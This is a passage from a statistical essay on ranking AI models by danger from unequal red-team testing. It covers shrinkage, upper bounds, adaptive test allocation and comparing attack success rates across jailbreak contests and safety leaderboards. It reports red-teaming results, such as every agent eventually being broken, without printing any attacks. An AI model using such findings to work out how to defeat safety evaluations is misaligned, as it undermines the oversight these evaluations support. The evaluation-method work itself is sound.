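Chen and colleagues also show how to judge such rules without trusting a prior. One family of rules selects a candidate if its score exceeds k plus β standard errors, so a negative β lowers the threshold more for more uncertain candidates. Averaging the scores of the selected candidates would overstate the gain because of the winner's curse. Their estimate subtracts a correction that depends mainly on candidates close to the threshold, where luck is most likely to have decided the selection. With many candidates, an evaluator could use this estimate to see how much average gain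 is lost by choosing a precautionary β. Whether avoiding misses is worth that loss still depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

### Ranking by an upper bound

A simpler precautionary rule ranks models by the highest rate they could plausibly have, measured by the 95% upper posterior bound. The true rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding this bound, which in the normal model is the posterior mean plus 1.64 posterior standard deviations. The table compares the three measures and adds an untested model, whose posterior is the prior.

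| Model | Flag if a miss costs more than this many false flags | Expected excess (points) | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 1.45 | 41.7% |
| B | 2.4 | 1.31 | 40.6% |
| C | 3.0 | 0.56 | 36.5% |
| Untested | 9.0 | 0.47 | 36.4% |
| D | 18 | 0.04 | 32.8% |

Ranking by the upper bound puts A, B, C and D back in their raw order. It also places the untested model above D, whose 525 attempts make a rate much above the bar unlikely.

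The choice of upper bound implies how much worse a miss is than a false flag. A model's 95% upper bound is above the bar exactly when its tail probability is above 5%. That is the flagging threshold when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false flag. D's upper bound is above the bar by a few hundredths of a point. An evaluator who finds 19 to 1 excessive can use a smaller upper bound, such as the 90% one, which corresponds to 9 to 1.

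Environmental regulators use upper bounds for similar reasons. In Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, assessors estimate people's exposure from the average concentration of a contaminant. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1992) tells them to use the 95% upper confidence limit of that average, because nobody can know the true average from limited samples and the upper limit provides reasonable confidence that the assessment will not underestimate it.

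The upper limit can be far above the average. In the guidance's example, 15 soil samples contain between 10 and 1,300 milligrams of chromium per kilogram, with an average of about 175. The upper limit is 502 if the concentrations follow a lognormal distribution, which is typical of soil, and 325 if the assessor wrongly assumes a normal one. More samples bring the limit closer to the average. With very few, the limit can be above the highest measurement. If collecting more is impractical, the assessor may use the highest measurement instead under the guidance, although the true average may be higher still.

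Superfund assessors apply the upper bound to one site at a time to avoid underestimating its danger, not to rank sites. The precedent therefore supports caution about each candidate more than it supports ranking candidates by their upper bounds.

### Candidates that have never failed

Upper bounds are especially useful for models with no unsafe results, whose simple standard error is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n safe results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

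95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model gives no unsafe results in 30 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of unsafe results is 9.5%. After 1,000 attempts with none, the bound is 0.3%. It is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. A model needs 299 safe results in a row to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. These figures assume independent attempts, so thirty variations on one failed attack provide much less evidence about other attacks.

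With the Beta(3, 12) prior used earlier, 0 in 30 gives a posterior mean of 6.7%, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 13.6%. It rises because most models in the population the prior describes misbehave fairly often.

Ranking by upper bound can seem wrong. A model with 20 unsafe results in 1,000 attempts has an upper bound of about 2.9% without a prior, so it ranks as less dangerous than one with no unsafe results in 30 attempts. That order makes sense for deciding which model to test next, but it would be misleading as a public statement about which model is more dangerous.

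### A verdict or a request for more testing

A flag can be a public verdict that a model is dangerous or a request to test it further. A mistaken verdict can damage a developer's reputation or keep a useful product off the market. When a flag only requests more tests, the only harm from a mistake is the extra testing, so F is much smaller and the threshold for a flag should be lower.

OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, separates clear violations from uncertain results when its inspectors measure chemicals in the air. The inspector divides the measured exposure by the legal limit, then adds and subtracts the measurement error to get 95% upper and lower confidence limits. If the lower confidence limit is above 1, the employer has broken the rule. If the upper one is at or below 1, there is no violation. Any other result is a "possible overexposure", and the inspector should consider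 taking more samples, depending on how serious the hazard is.

The agency's manual gives an example involving carbaryl, an insecticide with a limit of 5 milligrams per cubic metre. One eight-hour sample measured 6.07, or 1.21 times the limit. The error in that ratio was 0.23, so the range ran from 0.98 to 1.44, which did not establish a violation. In a second version, two four-hour samples had almost the same average, but combining them reduced the error enough to raise the bottom of the range to 1.01, which established a violation.

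The North Carolina Department of Labor follows the same scheme and tells its inspectors not to issue a citation for a possible overexposure. Inspectors also consider how close the lower limit is to 1 when they decide whether to take more samples.

More testing is useful only if it could change a decision. The next table shows how another 100 attempts would affect the results for each of the four models, with the new standard errors estimated from current scores. The last column gives the chance that the posterior mean would then be above the bar, which would justify flagging the model if misses and false flags are equally bad.

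| Model | Posterior standard deviation now | After 100 more attempts | Chance that the posterior mean ends above 32.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3 points | 4.3 points | 25% |
| B | 7.1 points | 4.0 points | 26% |
| C | 3.7 points | 2.9 points | 14% |
| D | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | less than 0.01% |

The chance depends on how much the new tests are expected to reduce the variance. Before the tests, the future posterior mean is normally distributed around the current one, with a variance equal to the old posterior variance minus the new one. For A, that is 69.2 − 18.3 = 50.9, so its posterior mean will typically move by about 7 points. D's posterior mean is 3.2 points below the bar and will typically move by less than one point.

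Testing A could also clear it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, A is currently flagged, but 100 more attempts would remove the flag about 46% of the time. An evaluator who can run 100 more attempts should therefore run them on A or B, even though both have lower posterior means than C and D.

### Finding the worst few with confidence bounds

An evaluator who can keep testing can use the results so far to choose which model to test next. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* that testing every model equally wastes effort on models that are clearly out of contention. They studied human evaluation of translation models, where each judgement is expensive.

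Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, give an algorithm called LUCB for finding the top k of N candidates. It takes a tolerance ε and an acceptable probability of error δ. Applied to danger scores, it works as follows:

1. Test every candidate once.
2. Put an interval around each score, extending √(ln(1.25·N·r⁴/δ)/(2n)) either way, where n is the number of attempts on that candidate and r is the current round.
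3. Provisionally list the k candidates with the highest scores.
4. Find the listed candidate with the lowest lower bound and the unlisted candidate with the highest upper bound. These two are the most likely to be on the wrong side of the cut-off.
5. If the unlisted candidate's upper bound is less than ε above the listed candidate's lower bound, stop and report the list.
6. Otherwise, test both candidates once more and return to step 2.

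With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the final list has a true rate no more than ε below that of the true kth most dangerous model. A model with a lower rate than that can appear on the list only if some candidate's interval missed that candidate's true rate. The intervals are wide enough that the chance of any such miss, across all candidates and rounds, is below δ.

Suppose the evaluator wants to find the two most dangerous models among A, B, C and D, with δ at 5%, and A and B are on the provisional list. If the existing 696 attempts had come from about 350 rounds of two attempts each, A would have the lower of the two lower bounds on the list, and C would have the higher of the two upper bounds off it. The algorithm would therefore test A and C next, not D.

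Candidates far from the cut-off need few attempts. A candidate's gap is the distance between its true rate and the nearest true rate on the other side of the cut-off. The expected total number of attempts grows no faster than H · log(H/δ), where H is the sum of 1/gap² over all candidates, with any gap below ε/2 counted as ε/2. Some of this testing is unavoidable. *The Simulator* (Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht, 2017) proves that even an evaluator who knows all the true rates, but not which candidate has which, needs a total number of attempts roughly proportional to the sum of 1/gap² to identify the top candidate reliably.

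The formal guarantee requires many attempts. If the four models had almost equal true rates, LUCB would need about 40,000 attempts on each to stop with a tolerance of 5 points. In an experiment in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019), LUCB needed several million samples to certify a candidate that was still very far from the best. However, the tolerance affects when LUCB stops but not what it tests, so an evaluator can run it until the budget runs out and use the provisional list without the guarantee.

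Zouhar and colleagues show that always testing the model with the highest upper bound is not guaranteed to find the correct order of all the models, however long the testing runs. They prove that a method does find it if every model always keeps some minimum chance of being tested next. One of their simplest methods tests every model a few times, then picks the next one with probability inversely proportional to its current rank.

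Choosing each test based on earlier results also undermines ordinary confidence intervals, which assume that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Bayesian posterior remains valid. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) constructs confidence intervals that allow for this kind of selection and reports needing fewer evaluations on real benchmarks.

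### Rewards for permitting or avoiding tests

Developers can influence how much testing their models get, for example by limiting outsiders' access. The ranking rule affects whether doing so is worthwhile. The next table gives the average value for a dangerous model and an ordinary one under three rules, with little testing (A's standard error) or a lot (D's).

| Ranking rule | True rate 40%, little testing | True rate 40%, much testing | True rate 20%, little testing | True rate 20%, much testing |
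|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 26.2% | 39.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 95% upper posterior bound | 39.8% | 42.5% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| Score plus 1.64 standard errors | 64.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 23.3% |

When models are ranked by posterior mean, the developer of the dangerous model makes it look 13 points safer by keeping testers away. Ranking by the upper posterior bound gives the developer of the ordinary model a strong reason to allow tests, but the dangerous model still looks slightly safer without them. Under this ranking, models look safer untested if their true rate is above 36%. About 5% of models are in that group, and they are the ones an evaluator most wants to test.

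Only the last rule, an upper bound without a prior, rewards every developer for allowing tests. But it ranks an ordinary model with little testing above a well-tested model that is twice as dangerous.

Toxicologists have faced a similar problem. For decades, they based safety limits on the highest dose at which a study found no significant harmful effect. Crump (1984) objected that smaller experiments tend to produce higher, more lenient doses, although larger experiments should do so because they can provide stronger evidence of safety. Crump proposed choosing a small increase in harm, such as 1% or 10%, and using the lower confidence limit of the dose that causes it. The lower limit is the cautious choice for a dose, and a larger study usually raises it.

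The Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*, updated in February 2026, repeats the objection to the older method and adds that the method discourages larger, better-designed studies. A danger list that names only models proved dangerous has the same flaw, because a developer can stay off it by making proof impossible.

Upper-bound rules can be unfair to developers with little money. An ordinary model needs about 400 attempts to reach a standard error of 2 points. If each attempt takes an expert an hour, a large company could easily pay for the testing, but a start-up or university group might not be able to, and its model would look dangerous because it had been tested too little. An evaluator can reduce this unfairness by paying for a minimum number of attempts on every model and reserving the harshest treatment for developers who refuse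 the free tests.

### Lists full of barely tested models

The main objection to putting uncertain models first is that the list will mostly name models nobody knows much about. How serious this is depends on the type of bound. In the earlier example of a population with four equal groups, if models are ranked by score plus 1.64 standard errors, about 73% of the top tenth come from the least tested quarter and less than 2% from the two best-tested quarters combined. A model with no tests has an upper bound of 100%, so it comes first.

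Ranking by the upper posterior bound is much less extreme. The least tested quarter of models makes up 36% of the list, and a model with no tests is left off because its bound of 36.4% is below the 39.5% cut-off. Even so, only about 53% of the listed models are truly in the top tenth, compared with 61% when ranking by tail probability.

If the list is a queue for testing, the problem may be temporary. Each barely tested model either drops out after more attempts or stays because the new results support its place. A cap, such as three places in ten for models with fewer than 50 attempts, keeps the rest of the list useful in the meantime. But if new models arrive faster than the evaluator can test them, those beyond the cap get neither a test nor a warning. Filling some of the capped places at random would at least mean that no developer could be sure of avoiding both.

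Two lists are better when the evaluator both publishes verdicts and orders tests. The verdict list could require a 95% lower bound above the bar, as OSHA does for violations, and the testing list only an upper bound above it. None of the four models would make the verdict list, and all four would make the testing list. The evaluator should rank the testing list by how likely new results are to change the verdict. By that measure, B and A come first, and more attempts on D are pointless.

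Separate lists don't help if the evaluator must decide before anyone can run more tests, as when a developer plans to release a model the next day. The evaluator then has to use the results already available to weigh the harm of missing a dangerous model against the harm of flagging a safe one. Separate lists also fail if journalists and customers treat the testing list as an accusation. A false flag on that list would do nearly as much harm as a false verdict, so the evaluator would need to keep the list private or raise the threshold for putting a model on it.

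## Whether the amount of testing predicts danger

Every ranking that uses the population prior, whether it discounts uncertain models or puts them first, assumes prior independence, meaning that how much a model has been tested is unrelated to how dangerous it is. If the population mean is wrong for lightly tested models, shrinkage pulls their scores toward the wrong value.

Suppose that models tested as little as A have a different mean true rate from the rest, with the same spread of 10 points:

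| Mean of lightly tested models | A's posterior mean | Probability that A's true rate exceeds 32.8% | A's place by posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.1% | 0.08 | Last |
| 20% | 28.0% | 0.28 | Last |
| 30% | 34.9% | 0.60 | First |

A mean of 23.4% would bring A level with C. The same 10-point changes would move D's posterior mean by only 0.4 points. The spread also matters. If lightly tested models had a mean of 20% but a spread of 20 points, A's posterior mean would be 36.6%.

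The effect on a whole list can be large. Suppose half the models are lightly tested, with A's standard error and a mean true rate of 30%, and the other half have D's standard error and a mean true rate of 20%. About 82% of the models with true rates above 35% are lightly tested. If the evaluator shrinks every score toward 20%, lightly tested models make up only 20% of those with posterior means above 35%. If the evaluator shrinks each score toward the mean of its own half, they make up about 75%.

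### Noisy neighbourhoods with better prospects

*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2026) examines a case where the assumption fails. It uses data from the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from each American census tract (a small neighbourhood) fare as adults. One of the Atlas's measures is the chance that a Black child from a relatively poor family reaches the top fifth of the income distribution.

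Tracts with many poor Black families have more data on this measure, so their estimates have smaller standard errors. These tracts also tend to be poorer, and children who grow up in them have worse prospects. The noisiest estimates therefore tend to come from the tracts where children have the best prospects.

Chen tested for this by plotting the average estimate at each standard error, using tracts in the 20 largest commuting zones. Random errors average to zero, so this curve also shows the average true rate at each standard error. If true rates were independent of standard errors, as prior independence assumes, the curve would be flat. The curve rose, and its 95% confidence band ruled out a flat line.

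Standard shrinkage can put two tracts in the wrong order. It ranked the Englewood tract in New Jersey above the East Richmond tract in California, although two facts favoured East Richmond. East Richmond's raw estimate was about five percentage points higher, and tracts measured as imprecisely as East Richmond also averaged about five points more than tracts measured as precisely as Englewood. Shrinkage reversed the order because it pulled East Richmond's noisier estimate further toward an overall mean that was too low for it.

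The usual way of estimating that mean can make the problem worse. Some analysts weight each score by 1/s², which is efficient if prior independence holds. In the half-and-half population above, the weighted mean would be 20.2%, although the average true rate is 25%. The well-tested half would almost entirely determine where the lightly tested half's scores end up.

### Letting the prior depend on the standard error

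Chen's solution is to let the mean and spread of the prior vary with the standard error. Write a candidate's true rate as

t = m(s) + √v(s) · u,

where m(s) and v(s) are the mean and variance of true rates among candidates with standard error s. The remaining term, u, has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution at every standard error. This is a *conditional location-scale model*: the standard error can shift or stretch the prior but cannot change its shape. If m(s) and v(s) are constant, the model reduces to prior independence.

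Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Estimate m(s) with a smooth regression of the scores on the standard errors. Then estimate v(s) by regressing the squared distances from that curve on the standard errors and subtracting s².
2. Subtract m(s) from each score, then divide the result and the standard error by √v(s). The rescaled standard errors no longer predict u, so an ordinary nonparametric fit can estimate its distribution.
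3. Calculate each candidate's posterior for u and convert it back to a rate.

If u is normal, the result is the usual shrinkage formula with two changes:

posterior mean = m(s) + (X − m(s)) · v(s)/(v(s) + s²).

Estimating two curves requires more data than estimating two numbers. Chen proves that the resulting loss of accuracy shrinks nearly as fast as it could under any method, but more slowly than it would with a single prior for all candidates. The assumed shape could also be wrong. For example, the only extremely dangerous models might be a few lightly tested ones. Chen shows that the error then stays within a fixed multiple of the best worst-case error, but notes that this guarantee is weak. Ignoring the scores and giving every candidate its group's mean would also satisfy it.

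### Better estimates and better selections

Chen compared the methods in simulations modelled on 15 Opportunity Atlas measures, covering adult income and incarceration for several groups of children. The simulations did not assume that the prior had the same shape at every standard error. Accuracy was scored on a scale where raw estimates get 0% and estimates that use the true prior get 100%. The medians across the 15 measures were:

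| Prior | Without tract characteristics | With tract characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| One normal prior for all tracts | 31% | 72% |
| One flexible prior for all tracts | 50% | 81% |
| Normal, with mean depending on log standard error | 74% | 89% |
| Chen's flexible method | 86% | 95% |

After adjusting for characteristics such as poverty and education (last column), Chen's method captured over 90% of the possible gain on every measure, while the standard normal prior captured as little as 50% on some. A simpler change, using a normal prior whose mean is linear in the log of the standard error, did almost as well as Chen's flexible method.

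These simulations measure the accuracy of estimates, not the quality of a list. Chen tested selection on the actual data by choosing the top third of tracts in each commuting zone. Fair scoring needed a second set of estimates with independent errors, but the Atlas does not publish the individual records. Chen instead made two copies of each estimate X with a technique called the *coupled bootstrap*:

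training copy = X + √ω · s · W

test copy = X − s · W/√ω.

Here W is drawn from a standard normal distribution and ω is a number the analyst chooses. The shared error in X contributes s² to the covariance of the two copies and the added noise contributes −s², so the copies have independent errors if the original errors are normal. With ω = 1/9, the procedure is like using 90% of the records to select tracts and 10% to check them.

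The table gives the estimated average among the selected tracts for three of the measures, with adjustment for tract characteristics in the last two columns:

| Measure | Raw scores | Standard shrinkage | Chen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children who reach the top fifth of incomes | 7.8% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| Black men who are incarcerated | 12.0% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| Average income rank of all children | 47.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

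Standard shrinkage selected worse tracts than the raw scores on four of the 15 measures, and on nearly all of them without the adjustment for tract characteristics. The incarceration results are the closest parallel to a list of the most dangerous models, since the task is to find the places with the highest rates of a bad outcome. For average income rank, where Chen could infer little about true values from the standard errors, the choice of method hardly mattered.

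### When the data do not settle the direction

Even with thousands of tracts, the Atlas can leave the link between precision and mobility uncertain. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (Petrou-Zeniou, 2026) studied the average adult earnings rank of low-income children and found two priors that both fit the data. Noisily measured tracts had higher mobility under one prior and lower mobility under the other. The two priors led to substantially different selections of tracts in Seattle.

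Petrou-Zeniou's solution is to find the selections that hold up under every prior consistent with the data. For a score X and standard error s, the claim that the posterior mean equals c can be written as

∫ (t − c) · φ((X − t)/s) · g(s, t) dt = 0,

where g is the joint density of standard errors and true rates. The method tests this claim for all combinations of X, s and c, and limits the chance of even one false rejection. The values of c that survive form a band for the posterior mean, and the bands for different tracts can safely be compared.

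For a list of the top third of Seattle's neighbourhoods, the method could confidently include 9% of the neighbourhoods and exclude 44%. It could not confidently include or exclude the remaining 47%. These results are about the list that someone who knew the prior would make from the same noisy scores, which may differ from the true top third.

A Bayesian alternative averages over the possible priors. Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026), in *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*, put priors on all three parts of Chen's model (the mean curve, the spread curve and the shape). When they compared the same tracts as Chen, their estimates were similar to Chen's, but their posterior left much more doubt about which tract ranked higher. Chen's method understates the uncertainty in the ranking because it treats the fitted curves as exact.

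That matters more when there are few candidates. Ignatiadis and Kankanala point to applications with 108 firms, 75 nurse practitioners and 68 policies, which are closer in size to a list of AI models than to the Atlas. Their method also avoids dividing by the estimated spread, which makes Chen's method unstable when the true rates at some standard error are nearly identical.

### Judging a rule by its payoff

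An evaluator who doubts every available prior can still use one to generate possible rules and then judge those rules by their results. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues designed the estimate of a rule's average gain that appeared earlier as a check on precautionary rules.

As before, selecting a candidate gains t − k. If the rule selects candidates whose scores exceed a threshold d, the expected gain is (t − k) times the probability that X is above d. The evaluator doesn't know t, but a property of the normal distribution called Stein's identity gets around this. For any smooth function F,

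expected value of (X − k)F(X) − s²F′(X) = (t − k) × expected value of F(X).

The left side uses only the score and its standard error. If F jumped from 0 to 1 at d, the right side would be exactly the expected gain, but a jump has no derivative. The method therefore uses a steep, slightly oscillating curve instead, which introduces an error that shrinks very quickly as the curve gets steeper. Averaging the left side over all candidates estimates the rule's gain without assuming how true rates are distributed.

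The rules themselves can come from a prior. In the normal model, a posterior mean exceeds k when

X > k + (k − m(s)) · s²/v(s).

At a cost of 30%, a model with A's standard error would need a score above 75% to be listed if its group's mean is 10%, above 52.5% if the mean is 20%, and above 30% if the mean is 30%. With enough models, the estimated payoff shows which of these thresholds works best, even if none of the priors is right.

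Chen and colleagues tested this in simulations where the mean true rate had a sharp bump at certain standard errors, but the rules modeled it as a straight line. The average payoff was 0.201 for selecting every positive score and 0.228 for the usual empirical Bayes fit. Choosing the line with the highest estimated payoff raised the average to 0.267, close to the 0.278 of the best straight-line rule. This line predicted individual true rates less accurately than one fitted for accuracy, but it better separated the candidates worth selecting from the rest.

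The gains on real data were smaller. In the Opportunity Atlas, tuning clearly helped rules based on simple priors but made little difference to those based on flexible ones. Another application was choosing which firms to investigate, using the data behind the discrimination report card described earlier, which cover about 125 job listings at each of 108 firms. Standard shrinkage had a payoff 39% below that of a nonparametric prior. Tuning reduced the shortfall to 25%, so using a better prior helped more than tuning a poor one.

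A third application covered 331 Netflix experiments on product features. Companies often adopt a change only if its estimated effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If adopting a change cost nothing, a threshold near zero had the highest estimated payoff. The 1.96 threshold made sense only if adopting a change cost about twice the median estimated effect.

The method has limits for a danger list. It requires a value for k, approximately normal errors and many candidates. Like the posterior mean, it adds up gains, so it gives no special weight to a single extreme model.

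### Why some AI models get more testing

Evaluators may test a model more because they suspect it is dangerous. Lightly tested models would then be safer than average, and standard shrinkage would overstate their danger. This would barely affect a list ranked by posterior mean, which includes few of these models anyway, but it would affect the precautionary rules more. Suppose models with A's standard error have a true mean of 10%, and a model is listed if its 95% upper posterior bound is above 39.5%. About 5.5% of these models would be listed if the evaluator assumed a mean of 20%, compared with 0.2% under the correct mean.

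The prior for a model should depend on how much it was tested only when the amount of testing reflects information from outside the scores, such as a user's report of a serious failure. Suppose an evaluator runs ten attempts on every model and 100 more on those that did worst. The heavily tested models will be more dangerous on average, but the results that prompted the extra tests are already in their scores. Giving those models a higher prior mean would count the first ten attempts twice.

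Heavily tested models could instead be safer, because prominent models attract more researchers and their developers may have more money to spend on safeguards. Lightly tested models would then be more dangerous than average, and standard shrinkage would hide them, as it hid the promising neighbourhoods in the Atlas. However, prominent models are also often the most capable, which could make them more dangerous on tests that require skill.

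Differences in access could also make light testing a sign of either safety or danger. Anyone with suitable hardware can test a model whose weights are public, and can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. If that makes open-weight models both better tested and more dangerous, lightly tested models will be safer than average. But a developer who expects bad results may keep testers out, which would make light testing a warning sign. If the prior reflected this second pattern, developers would gain less from secrecy, because the scores of closed-off models would be pulled toward a higher mean.

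These explanations are hard to separate. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues organised, Gemini 2.5 Pro received more attempts than Claude Opus 4.5 and had a much higher attack success rate. The platform hid the models' names, so fame is unlikely to explain the extra attempts. Attackers may have kept targeting Gemini because their attacks were working, but two models out of 13 are too few to establish a pattern. Both models received so many attempts that shrinkage would barely change either score.

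### A check for evaluators

The simplest check is to regress the scores on the log of the standard error, as in the straight-line version of Chen's method. But the standard error of a danger score can predict danger even when all models were tested equally. For example, two models tested 100 times each, with true rates of 5% and 30%, have standard errors of 2.2 and 4.6 points. Chen notes this problem for binary outcomes and suggests replacing each score X with arcsin √X, whose variance is about 1/(4n) whatever the true rate, where n is the number of attempts. The evaluator can then regress the transformed scores on log n. A clear slope means that the amount of testing predicts danger.

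A flat slope is weaker evidence, especially with few models. Suppose an evaluator has 54 models, half with A's standard error and half with D's. The difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so the evaluator would usually miss a true difference of 5 points. A difference of only 3.4 points is enough to bring A level with C. The evaluator should also recalculate the list with several plausible means for the lightly tested group and report which models change places.

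The spread is even harder to estimate. With 27 lightly tested models, the estimate of v(s) would have a standard error of about 90 around a true value of 100. The estimate could easily be close to zero, and the evaluator would then ignore those models' scores almost completely. With so few models, it is safer to let only the mean vary and use the same spread for all models.

Often the amount of testing predicts danger only because it is linked to something else, such as the developer, the release date or whether the weights are open. The evaluator can then adjust for that factor by shrinking each score toward the mean for similar models, as in the earlier example of model families. Suppose open-weight models average 26%, closed ones average 14%, and each group has a spread of 8 points. The posterior mean for A would be 30.4% if its weights are open and 21.1% if they are closed. Models differ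 less within a group than across the whole population, so the estimate keeps 22% of the distance between A's score and the mean, down from 31%.

When a developer has only a few other models, their average should itself be shrunk toward the overall mean. Suppose the variance of true rates is 50 between developers and 50 among each developer's models, and a developer's three other models average 40% with standard errors of 10 points each. As an estimate of the developer's mean, that average has an error variance of (50 + 100)/3, or 50. This equals the variance between developers, so the evaluator should move the average halfway to the overall mean of 20%, to 30%, before using it as the target for A.

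The final list should still rank models by their full posterior means. Like the size-adjusted list described earlier, a ranking by distance from the group's mean would show only which models are unusual for their group.

Developers could fairly object that group means make a model's score depend partly on other models' behaviour. A small company's safe open-weight model would rank as more dangerous because other open-weight models are dangerous. A single prior for all models has a similar flaw. The objection is strongest when the list is published as a judgement of the models, and weakest when it is only used to choose which models to test next, since more test attempts on a model reduce its group's influence on its score.

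After adjusting for these characteristics, the evaluator should check again whether the number of attempts predicts the scores. In the Atlas, Chen found that standard errors still predicted several measures after adjusting for tract characteristics.

It is unclear whether any published safety benchmark includes a check of whether the amount of testing predicts danger. The evidence that this check matters comes from data on neighbourhoods, and it does not show whether AI models that get more testing tend to be more or less dangerous. The check matters less for FAR.AI's leaderboard, because all its models get the same tests. Outsiders cannot run it for Gray Swan's November contest using only the totals on the tracker's front page.

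## Whether scores from unequal testing measure the same thing

An evaluator with the right prior can still rank models wrongly if their scores measure different things. The same model may have a different true rate under a different test protocol.

The normal model assumes that a score X has the true rate t as its average. If the protocol adds a systematic error b, the average score is t + b, and the average posterior mean becomes

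m + (t + b − m) · v/(v + s²).

More testing reduces s², so the fraction approaches 1 and the estimate approaches t + b. Shrinkage discounts luck but leaves almost all of the systematic error in well-tested models' scores.

### Scores that rise with the number of attempts

A rate per attempt is the number of unsafe results divided by the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of producing an unsafe result, the rate's expected value is the same after ten attempts as after 1,000, and only the standard error changes. Gray Swan reports its chemical and biological results as the chance of a break within one attempt, which is a rate of this kind.

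Other scores count a request as broken if any attempt at it succeeds. If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

expected share of requests broken = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Rate per attempt | Broken after 10 attempts | Broken after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

A model with a 5% rate and ten attempts per request looks safer than one with a 2% rate and 100 attempts.

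Shrinkage barely reduces the gap that unequal testing creates. Suppose two models both have a 2% rate per attempt, and an evaluator gives them the same 200 requests, trying each request 10 times on one model and 100 times on the other. Their expected scores are 18.3% and 86.7%, with standard errors of 2.7 and 2.4 points. If the population has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 points, the posterior means are 18.7% and 86.4%. Adding more requests would only make the evaluator more confident that the models differ, even though their rates are the same.

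The worst result found gets worse with more testing, just as the top score is more inflated when more models compete for first place. Total counts also rise with more testing. On Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* from 2025, OpenAI's o3 had 361 breaks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1,942. But o3 had faced only 14,724 chats, compared with 120,639 for Claude, so o3's rate per chat was higher, at 2.45% against 1.61%.

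With enough attempts, whether a model has been broken at least once no longer distinguishes it from other models. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a month-long contest with more than 2 million chats, in which attackers broke every agent. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies also reports that every system eventually broke, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Even when every model has been broken, evaluators can still rank them by the effort needed for the first successful attack.

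A rate per attempt can also mislead. Suppose a tester stops at the first unsafe result on each request, and the evaluator scores each request as one divided by the number of attempts, then averages the scores. If the true rate per attempt is p, the expected average is −p · ln p/(1 − p), which is about 8% when p is 2%. Dividing total unsafe results by total attempts avoids nearly all of this error when there are many requests. It doesn't correct for attackers improving during a contest, so o3's late entry may have inflated its rate.

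### Asking the same request five times

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, which can be far from true. On 3 December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published a safety list for AI agents. (Gray Swan's contest platform is also called Arena.) According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other AI models graded the results.

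| | Complied, per run | Complied in any of five runs | Prediction if all requests were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 15% | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% | 94.6% |

The predictions are much too high because some requests succeed nearly every time and others almost never do. Differences between models contribute to the gap in the first row but not to the gap in the second, which covers a single model.

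Two models that comply at the same rate per run can differ greatly under repeated attempts. Suppose one model always complies with 15% of requests and never with the rest, while another complies with every request 15% of the time. After five runs of each request, the first model's score is still 15%, but the second has complied at least once with about 56% of requests, which makes it more dangerous if attackers can keep trying.

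Every model on Arena's list had five runs per request, so either measure compares them fairly. Comparing one model's rate per run with another's any-of-five rate would not be fair. Converting between the two with the simple formula would not help, because it would turn the average any-of-five rate of 28.8% into 6.6% per run, less than half the measured rate.

It is safer to reduce the larger budget. If a request produced x unsafe results in n attempts, the chance that K of those attempts, drawn at random, include at least one is

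1 − C(n − x, K)/C(n, K).

If 3 of 100 attempts at a request gave unsafe results, 10 of those attempts picked at random have a 27% chance of including at least one unsafe result. Averaging this chance over all requests estimates the score the model would have had with ten attempts at each. This method requires a record of every attempt, and it fails if testers based later attempts on earlier ones.

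### What the scores are supposed to estimate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should first ask what each attack success rate estimates. An evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which requests matter and under what conditions the attacker works. Two rates support a conclusion about safety only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. The paper likens a mismatch to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

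Their main example is a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second had one. With 392 independent chances, even a method that succeeds on only 1% of responses would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

They also put 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent strength may have come from the number of tries.

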